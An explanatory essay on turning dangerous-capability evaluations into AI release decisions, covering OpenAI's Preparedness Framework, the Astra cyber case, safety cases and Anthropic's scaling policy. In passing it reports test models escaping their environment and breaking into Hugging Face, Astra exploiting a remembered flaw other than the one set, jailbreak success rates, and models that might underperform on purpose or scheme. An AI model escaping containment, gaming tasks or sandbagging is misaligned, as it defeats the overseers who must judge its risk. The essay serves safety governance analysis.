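# How Dangerous Capability Evaluation Results Should Translate into Deployment Decisions

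## What has to happen between a test result and a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run these tests before release. Most concern weapons of mass destruction, especially biological weapons, or cyberattacks. The results inform a deployment decision, which is the choice to release the model, release it with limits, delay its release, keep it for internal use or withhold it.

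A test score measures how often a model succeeded at a set of tasks, which is not enough to decide whether to release it. The decision also depends on who would misuse the model, what they could do without it, how much risk is tolerable, and how well the developer's safeguards work (refusals, misuse filters, restricted access, and protection against theft). Developers have put part of this reasoning into published policies, usually called frontier AI safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, described in advance, at which a developer says stronger protections are needed.

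### The main kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions with known answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. A virology test from SecureBio has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists to test practical laboratory knowledge. Developers can run question sets in days and compare one model with the next, but a model that answers the questions correctly may still be unable to carry out a project.

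Task environments come closer, because the model has to act. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model attacks a simulated network from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a range with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Some researchers want to go further and test models on real tasks in real surroundings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of this kind, in which a person may step in when an obstacle unrelated to the test stops the model, because the aim is to find the most the model can do.

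In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed test cannot do, but the results depend on who the specialists are and what tools and instructions they have. One criticism in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that matters for release decisions is that these exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears and rarely measure what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search.

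Trials with human participants supply that comparison. One group attempts a task with the model and another without it. The difference in their success rates is called uplift. Zhang reports a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. Such trials are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that the most realistic ones may be better suited to periodic checks than to testing every new model.

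### The chain from score to decision

Suppose that a model solves 60% of a set of hard security tasks, and that two members of the developer's review board, Ruth and Tom, must each recommend what to do with it. Neither disputes the 60%. To get from there to a recommendation they have to pass through a chain of inferences:

score → real capability → uplift for a real actor → harm given safeguards → acceptability of that harm → decision

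Inferring capability from a score requires an assumption about what capability is. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators usually leave this assumption unstated. Evaluators usually average results, as in classical test theory. That theory models an observed score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is true ability and ε is random error that averages out to zero. Every task counts equally, and the 60% is a noisy measurement of a single quantity. A cognitive diagnostic model, also from educational testing, treats ability as a list of separate skills. In its stricter version, a test-taker who lacks one skill will fail every task that requires it, barring lucky guesses.

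Suppose most of the failed tasks were long ones in which each step depended on the last. Ruth concludes that the model cannot keep a long operation on course, as a serious attacker would need it to. Tom suspects poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluators did not draw out the model's best performance, and expects that an attacker with a larger computing budget would get further. Both can find support in the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model's results on the cyber ranges kept improving up to the largest budget the testers allowed, which supports Tom's view. But the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

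Estimates of uplift depend on who the attacker is assumed to be. A model that solves hard tasks adds little for a criminal group that already employs people who can solve them, and perhaps a great deal for a student. Developers' policies differ widely on this. Of the twelve in Zhang's survey, the policy from Magic, a small developer, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, while those from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Uplift also depends on how often the attacker can try. If a model completes an attack in 3 attempts out of 10, and the attempts are independent, someone who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), compared with 30% for someone whom defenders lock out after the first failure. Ruth has professional criminals in mind and thinks the model would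 raise their chance of success by 2 percentage points. Tom is thinking of less skilled people with plenty of time, and his estimate is 8.

To get from uplift to harm, they need estimates of how many people would try, how many of those would get past the safeguards, and how much damage a success would do. Leaving damage aside for the moment, a crude version is:

extra successful attacks per year = N × b × (s₁ − s₀)

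Here N is the number of attempts each year by people who would turn to the model, b is the share of those attempts in which the safeguards fail to block the model's help, and s₁ and s₀ are the chances of success with and without that help. Suppose Ruth and Tom both accept 1,000 attempts a year. Ruth trusts the filters to stop nine in ten, so she sets b at 0.1 and estimates 2 extra successful attacks a year. Tom has seen users get round filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, so he sets b at 0.5 and estimates 40. Their estimates differ by a factor of twenty because they disagree by a factor of four on uplift and a factor of five on safeguards. The formula also leaves out people who would attack only because the model exists, and defenders who would use it to repair their systems first. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is no agreed method for turning even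 the most realistic trials into estimates of real-world risk.

Residual risk is the harm that Ruth or Tom still expects with safeguards in place, and further testing can't show whether it is acceptable. That depends on a risk tolerance, the amount of risk someone is willing to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in US aviation a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own tolerance, often implicitly, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* no established mechanism exists for checking their judgement before release. Ruth and Tom might well disagree about what is acceptable even if they agreed on how many extra attacks to expect. Ruth finds two a year tolerable given how much the model would help defenders. She also counts only marginal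 risk, the risk that a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible, and a competitor already sells something similar. Tom thinks forty is far too many, particularly if one of them hits a hospital, and does not see why a competitor's release should excuse another.

The last step, from judging whether a risk is acceptable to making a decision, depends on the available options. A risk that is too high if anyone can open an account may be tolerable if only vetted security firms can, because restricting access changes N and b. So the risk has to be estimated separately for each form of release, and again whenever the developer adds a safeguard. Ruth and Tom both read the test correctly, but Ruth recommends general release with filters, while Tom recommends offering the model only to a few defenders.

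Even a board that agreed on every step could go wrong in connecting them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences do not necessarily form a well-supported chain, because the conclusion of the first may not be the premise that the second requires. For example, the security tasks might have tested the bare model, the trial might have tested novices using a chat product, and the filter test might have used last month's version. Each study could be sound, but the three results could still fail to support a single chain of inference. Reynolds gives an example from legal research, where vendors advertised tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found invented content on more than 17% of queries.

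Developers can often skip most of the chain by comparing a new model with an earlier one. If the new model scores consistently below one that the company has already judged safe to release without special safeguards, the Forum's guide allows the company to infer that the new model is acceptable too. This is sensible for minor models, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement and doesn't help with a model more capable than any before it.

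### Similar scores, different releases

A disagreement similar to Ruth and Tom's happened in public in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Anthropic gave a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could secure important software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

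By the end of April the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the same network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On expert-level tasks it averaged 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. (The institute's earlier report gave Mythos Preview 73%, but 68.6% is the figure to compare with GPT-5.5's.) Yet GPT-5.5 was generally available, as Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted. The two companies may have differed over safeguards, risk tolerance or commercial advantage, but the scores don't show which. Anthropic was certainly wrong in estimating that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

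### The decisions open to a developer

"Release" covers several quite different acts. From the most open to the most closed, a developer can:

- publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. The developer can no longer monitor use, and cannot take the model back.
- offer the model to the general public through its own website or programming interface. It can then filter requests, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off.
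- release in stages, starting with a small group and widening access as evidence comes in.
- restrict access to vetted users. Glasswing began this way, and Anthropic (2026) has since turned the programme into three tiers of access for which security teams can apply.
- delay release until further tests or better safeguards are ready.
- keep the model for its own staff.
- withhold it from all use, stop developing it, or recall a model that is already out.

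Internal use is less safe than its place on the list suggests. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know very little about how they make that decision. Thieves may copy the weights, and a model that acts autonomously can do damage even if it has no customers. Reversible forms of release let a developer gather evidence while it can still intervene, which works for harms that build up gradually but does little against a sudden catastrophe.

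### Health technology assessment

Health systems also have to get from a test result to a decision when a trial shows that a new drug works. A regulator, such as the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, first judges whether the drug is safe and effective enough for a company to sell. Health technology assessment (HTA) is a separate public process for judging whether a health system should adopt a medicine, device or procedure, given the alternatives and usually the price. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes this judgment, and it can turn down a drug that the regulator has approved.

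HTA bodies also separate assessment from appraisal. Assessment means analysing the evidence to establish how large the benefit is, how certain it is, and which patients it applies to. Appraisal means judging what to do given that analysis, and at NICE an independent committee does this. In the chain from score to decision, the steps up to and including expected harm are mostly assessment, although choosing which attacker to worry about, for example, already takes some judgement. Deciding whether that harm is acceptable and making the final decision are appraisal. AI developers generally do both themselves, sometimes with different staff for each.

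There are four competing views on how to get from evaluation results to a release decision. The first is that developers should set capability thresholds in advance and base the decision on whether a model has reached them. The second is that the developer should argue, for each release, that the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough for the intended use. The third is that someone should estimate the harm a release would cause and compare it with a maximum tolerable level set in advance. The fourth is that an independent panel should make release decisions, as happens with health technologies. The panel would weigh the evidence in public, give its reasons, and be able to attach conditions.

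## First view: capability thresholds fixed in advance should decide

An if-then commitment is a rule that a developer writes before seeing the test results. Under such a rule, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before releasing the model or training it further. On this view, release decisions should follow from these rules, leaving as little as possible to argue about once the scores are in.

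### The case for writing the rule early

Ruth's and Tom's estimates of harm differed by a factor of twenty, and the week before a launch is a bad time to reconcile them. By then the company has spent a year on the model, customers are waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. Under that pressure, the estimate that permits a release tends to look more convincing than it should.

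Suppose the board had instead decided a year earlier that any model solving more than half of the hard security tasks would go only to vetted users until the filters stopped 99% of a fixed set of test attacks. Nobody would have known then which model would exceed the threshold or what a delay would cost. Now that a model has scored 60%, it would go only to vetted users until the filters passed, and Ruth and Tom wouldn't have to agree on how many attackers there are. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts for much the same reason.

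People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the rule, because someone who doubts that a model will ever help anyone build a weapon gives up little by promising precautions in case one does. The company's engineers can also use the rule to work out which safeguards to start building, months before they need them.

Outsiders can check a written rule against what the company did. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and thereby California's new AI safety law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this. A violation could cost the company millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Whether or not the group is right, it could hardly have made this accusation if OpenAI had promised only to use good judgement.

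### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. That version was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI released the model that tested it hardest. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

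The framework has three "tracked categories" of ability. An ability qualifies only if testers can measure it and it offers a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at Critical opens a new one.

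| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
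| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also protect the model against theft during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must be sufficient during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it does.

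The process runs as follows:

1. Staff put the model through automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand which suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical. They use a version that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide its ability. Slower studies, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials, serve as a check on the automated results.
2. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether it needs more evidence. It weighs everything available, including how good the tests were, so a score above the cut-off doesn't decide the matter by itself.
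3. Staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, records how well those work, and assesses the residual risk.
4. The group recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

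OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for a year at a time and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) has the same basic design. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The company runs early-warning tests with alert scores set below each level, which leaves time to prepare. Once a model reaches a level, staff must make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before external release. Models that could greatly accelerate AI research also need a safety case before large-scale internal use. The safety case must show that the risk has been reduced to a manageable level, a standard about as open to interpretation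 as "sufficiently minimize".

### The Astra case

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped from their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra, a more capable model still in development, took no part. But on 7 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed the company's first measures. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer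 had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a larger slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring alone took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covered. The threshold explains only some of these burdens, since OpenAI says it began the two-week pause in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

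The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on general release two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement.

#### Evidence that Astra had reached Critical

Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code and its later fix, and has to build an attack. It gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts lets it run code of its choice on the target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the result may be inflated because Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead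 exploited a different one it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. In the process, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to attack real software. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and stepped in only for safety and to check the results. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public release's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In a test on an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

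An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

#### Evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI generated the prompts by having other models attack its earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to test whether the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, someone who tried five prompts drawn at random from the set would have about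 a 36% chance of getting at least one past Astra (1 − 0.915⁵).

That test left out the filters that surround the released model. With the filters on, four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI also tested how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and reported that it stayed within limits better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor.

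Restricted access was the remaining safeguard. The public got a version that refuses most advanced security work, and only a handful of partners were to get the strongest cyber abilities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access afterwards through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. When asked to write a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks by default and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the restriction also stops some businesses and agencies from finding and repairing their own weaknesses.

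Outside reactions to the August slowdown were cautious. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said the slowdown showed the framework having an effect, but doubted that it would last under commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions and "neither is stopping". Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

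### What the threshold settled

The threshold made OpenAI act on a suspicion when it made the 7 August announcement, before it had confirmed anything and about a model that had not harmed anyone. Because Critical applies to development as well as release, the precautions began inside the company. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI framed the announcement around the threshold, and it was less free to keep quiet about Astra than a company with no such rule would have been.

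Deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold took judgement. The definition refers to flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and in the tests that OpenAI's experts supervised, Astra had beaten one browser and one operating system. Given Irregular's results, a company that wanted to avoid that conclusion could have argued that two systems weren't "many", or that the targets weren't hardened enough. To its credit, OpenAI took the cautious reading, but the wording did not require it to.

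Numerical cut-offs left less room for judgment in biology. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI had set the line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who outscores four in five peers, and Astra scored 56%. Astra passed three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. It passed one of the three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model. An outsider can redo that comparison from the published figures. The cut-offs still rest on opinion, though. OpenAI says most of its Critical cut-offs were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 external experts.

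The instruction to halt was less strict in practice than its wording suggests. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in August under the new controls, although someone who had read only the framework would have expected development to stop. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it only suspected that Astra was Critical at the time, and that it was specifying the missing standard by writing new security requirements. The company had also said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated and released Astra under the old text.

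The phrase "sufficiently minimize", on which the release depended, is also imprecise. The framework lists what the advisory group should consider: the model's ability, the threat, how well the safeguards work, and the risk already present from other companies' models. It doesn't state how much risk may remain or how sure the group must be, so readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is enough, or whether 80% would have been. Staff are supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the system card reports the refusal rate without a threshold. The full Safeguards Report is internal, partly because it contains details that would help attackers, so outsiders can't check whether a threshold was set.

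If Ruth and Tom had sat on the advisory group, both could have followed the framework faithfully and still disagreed. Ruth would have recommended release because the red-teaming firms found nothing serious, while Tom would have asked for another month because OpenAI's own searches kept finding jailbreaks. Under the framework, they would have had to decide between themselves whether the residual risk was acceptable.

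### Vague thresholds and changing ones

Critics saw this gap long before Astra. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the 2025 version was clearer than its predecessor. But he complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new framework's sections on safeguards contain little about the level of assurance safeguards must provide, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in practice, but the company mostly added a procedure: a report to write, a list of possible safeguards, and a group to review them.

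A company can also change a threshold as a model approaches it. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, with a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying that the risk did not fit its new criteria and that it would handle persuasion through other policies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this explanation unconvincing and thought that persuasion needed more than a response from society at large. In August 2026, with Astra close to release, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework because models were reaching its Critical levels. Anthropic had moved away from fixed thresholds earlier that year.

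Part of the trouble is that the people the rule is meant to restrain can loosen it, because the advisory group reviews changes to the framework and the leadership approves them. They also control the staff who apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, weeks before the Astra finding (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

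Supporters of thresholds can answer that a rule that never changed would be worse. Nobody in 2023 knew how companies would use models as agents, or that a model would break into another company during a test. Some of the 2025 changes were improvements. The first version checked safeguards by rerunning the dangerous capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI later judged this method flawed and replaced it with separate tests of each safeguard. A revision does the most damage when it lets through a model that the old rule would have stopped. A company could guard against this by applying each new version only to models it has not yet tested, and by publishing its reasons for every change. OpenAI published a change log in 2025. When OpenAI (2026) issued a companion document on legal requirements in May, it also described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, so regulators have some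 interest in changes to the framework.

The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. Fixing the release condition in advance as well, as Ruth and Tom's imaginary board did with its 99%, would remove most of the discretion in "sufficiently minimize" and let outsiders check the result. But someone has to choose the figure, and the right one depends on how attackers will behave, which product the filters protect, and who is allowed to use it. OpenAI was able to write a usable description of a Critical cyber ability years before it had a model that fitted, but it specified the safeguards such a model would need only during the four weeks when it was preparing to release one.

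## Second view: the developer should argue a case for each release

People who hold the second view expect other developers to have the same trouble as OpenAI in specifying safeguards ahead of time, because nobody knows a year ahead which tests will matter or which protections will work. They would let the developer wait until the model exists to specify safeguards, but would not allow its release until the developer had made a strong argument, from all the evidence, that releasing this model with these safeguards is safe enough.

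### Why argue instead of following a rule

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that each model was still well short of the company's capability thresholds. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company did so because the most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and because fixed tests might have missed new risks.

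Suppose Ruth and Tom's company keeps its rule about hard security tasks, and a new model scores 40%, under the 50% line. The model is also very good at phoning help desks and talking staff into resetting passwords. The rule allows its release because nobody thought of phone calls when writing it. A developer who had to argue that the model doesn't make serious attacks much more likely would have to address the phone calls, and failing to mention them would be a reason to refuse release.

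A written argument also shows where people disagree. Ruth and Tom differed over elicitation, attackers and filters all at once. If the developer had to state a position on each, Tom could dispute only the claim about filters.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets out such an argument in a structured form. Google DeepMind's framework requires one for its most capable models. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until the system is decommissioned.

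*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot find flaws in the software that runs power stations". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as the model's failure on 48 of 50 test tasks. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is that the tasks resemble real power-station software closely enough for failure on the tasks to predict failure on the real software.

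The method developed around machines that engineers build to a specification. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out, and often judge its safety by comparing it with another system that nobody certified. The model may also change after someone approves the case.

### A template for arguing that a model can't help attackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a full argument about cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, which holds that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. The alternatives accept that the model has the ability to do serious harm, but a control argument holds that safeguards stop it, while a trustworthiness argument holds that the model reliably behaves well.

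The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this claim into one about conventional attacks, which developers can test for, and one about novel attacks, which they can't foresee. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and tests at least the easiest, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model counts as giving serious help if it raises that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker.

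No one can safely test that on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. Ideally, real non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises using only internet search, and their scores set the pass mark. Evaluation results appear only at the bottom of the argument, six levels below the claim about cyber risk, in statements such as "the model did not outscore the apprentices at finding flaws".

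Everything in between has to hold as well. Goemans and colleagues call a reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence a defeater, and they list several:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the right attacks to worry about | Outside review of the choice | Attack methods that governments keep secret |
| The exercises stand in for real attacks | Experiments with people of different skill levels; expert opinion | Evaluators who pick tasks the model does badly; skills that combine in ways the scores miss |
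| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Extra training on the task; repeated improvement of prompts and tools; independent review | Attackers with better private data; a model that underperforms on purpose |
| The developer can cope with a new kind of attack | Monitoring; a revision procedure; an emergency plan | Harm that outpaces the response; commercial reluctance to switch the model off |

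Suppose apprentices score 35% at finding flaws and the model scores 20%, so the bottom claim holds. If an outside team then gives the model better tools and it scores 45%, that claim fails, and every claim that depends on it loses its support. The original 20% was accurate, but it only measured what the model could do with weaker tools.

The template assumes that someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable. It also assumes at several points that a list is complete, for instance that careless testing and deliberate underperformance are the main ways to underestimate a model. Goemans and colleagues think that dealing with this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

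Developers of the strongest models can probably no longer argue that their models can't help a non-expert carry out a cyberattack. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took over a simulated corporate network. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards hold. The evidence for this comes mostly from people trying to break the safeguards, and the capability score is used only to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

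A developer can also publish a safety case without making clear what decision it supports. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research.

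### How sure anyone can be of a case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what a safety case claims and how much confidence the claim deserves. If a forecaster's predictions of sunny days come true 19 times in 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in the next one. A decision-maker needs the equivalent figure for a safety case.

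They tried to calculate it for a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of confidence in the parts. To reach 95% overall, the developer needs about 99.3% in each:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If a case has seven independent components, a team that is 95% sure of each would be only 70% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the team would need to be about 99.3% sure of each component. That is enough even if the components aren't independent, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. A full case would have many more components, and some would concern attackers' future behaviour, about which nobody can honestly be 99.3% sure.

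Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence in it. Two independent arguments that each deserve 90% confidence would both be wrong only 1% of the time. But arguments about one model are rarely independent, because they tend to rest on the same elicitation work by the same staff. A developer could also make a weaker claim. It might be much surer that the chance of a very costly attack is below a stated figure than that the model poses no cyber risk at all.

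Barrett and colleagues had language models act as an expert panel to estimate the probabilities for the individual components, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily right. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, though the attempt improved the case by showing which doubts mattered most. They also want outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the case, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software prescribe how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much to do.

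Even a sound case is of little use to an executive who can't follow it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that a decision about whether to deploy can't be well justified unless whoever makes it sufficiently understands the system and the reasons for thinking it safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives diagrams where possible.

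### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first frontier safety framework, which Anthropic wrote in September 2023, was a threshold policy. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of safeguards that more capable models would require. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That month Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against chemical and biological weapons requests and defences against theft of the model.

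Version 3.0 replaced most of this structure on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

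The same thing had happened with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out this ability took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage.

Anthropic also thought it could not meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that listing specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid" and that it was better to focus on the argument a developer should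 be able to make.

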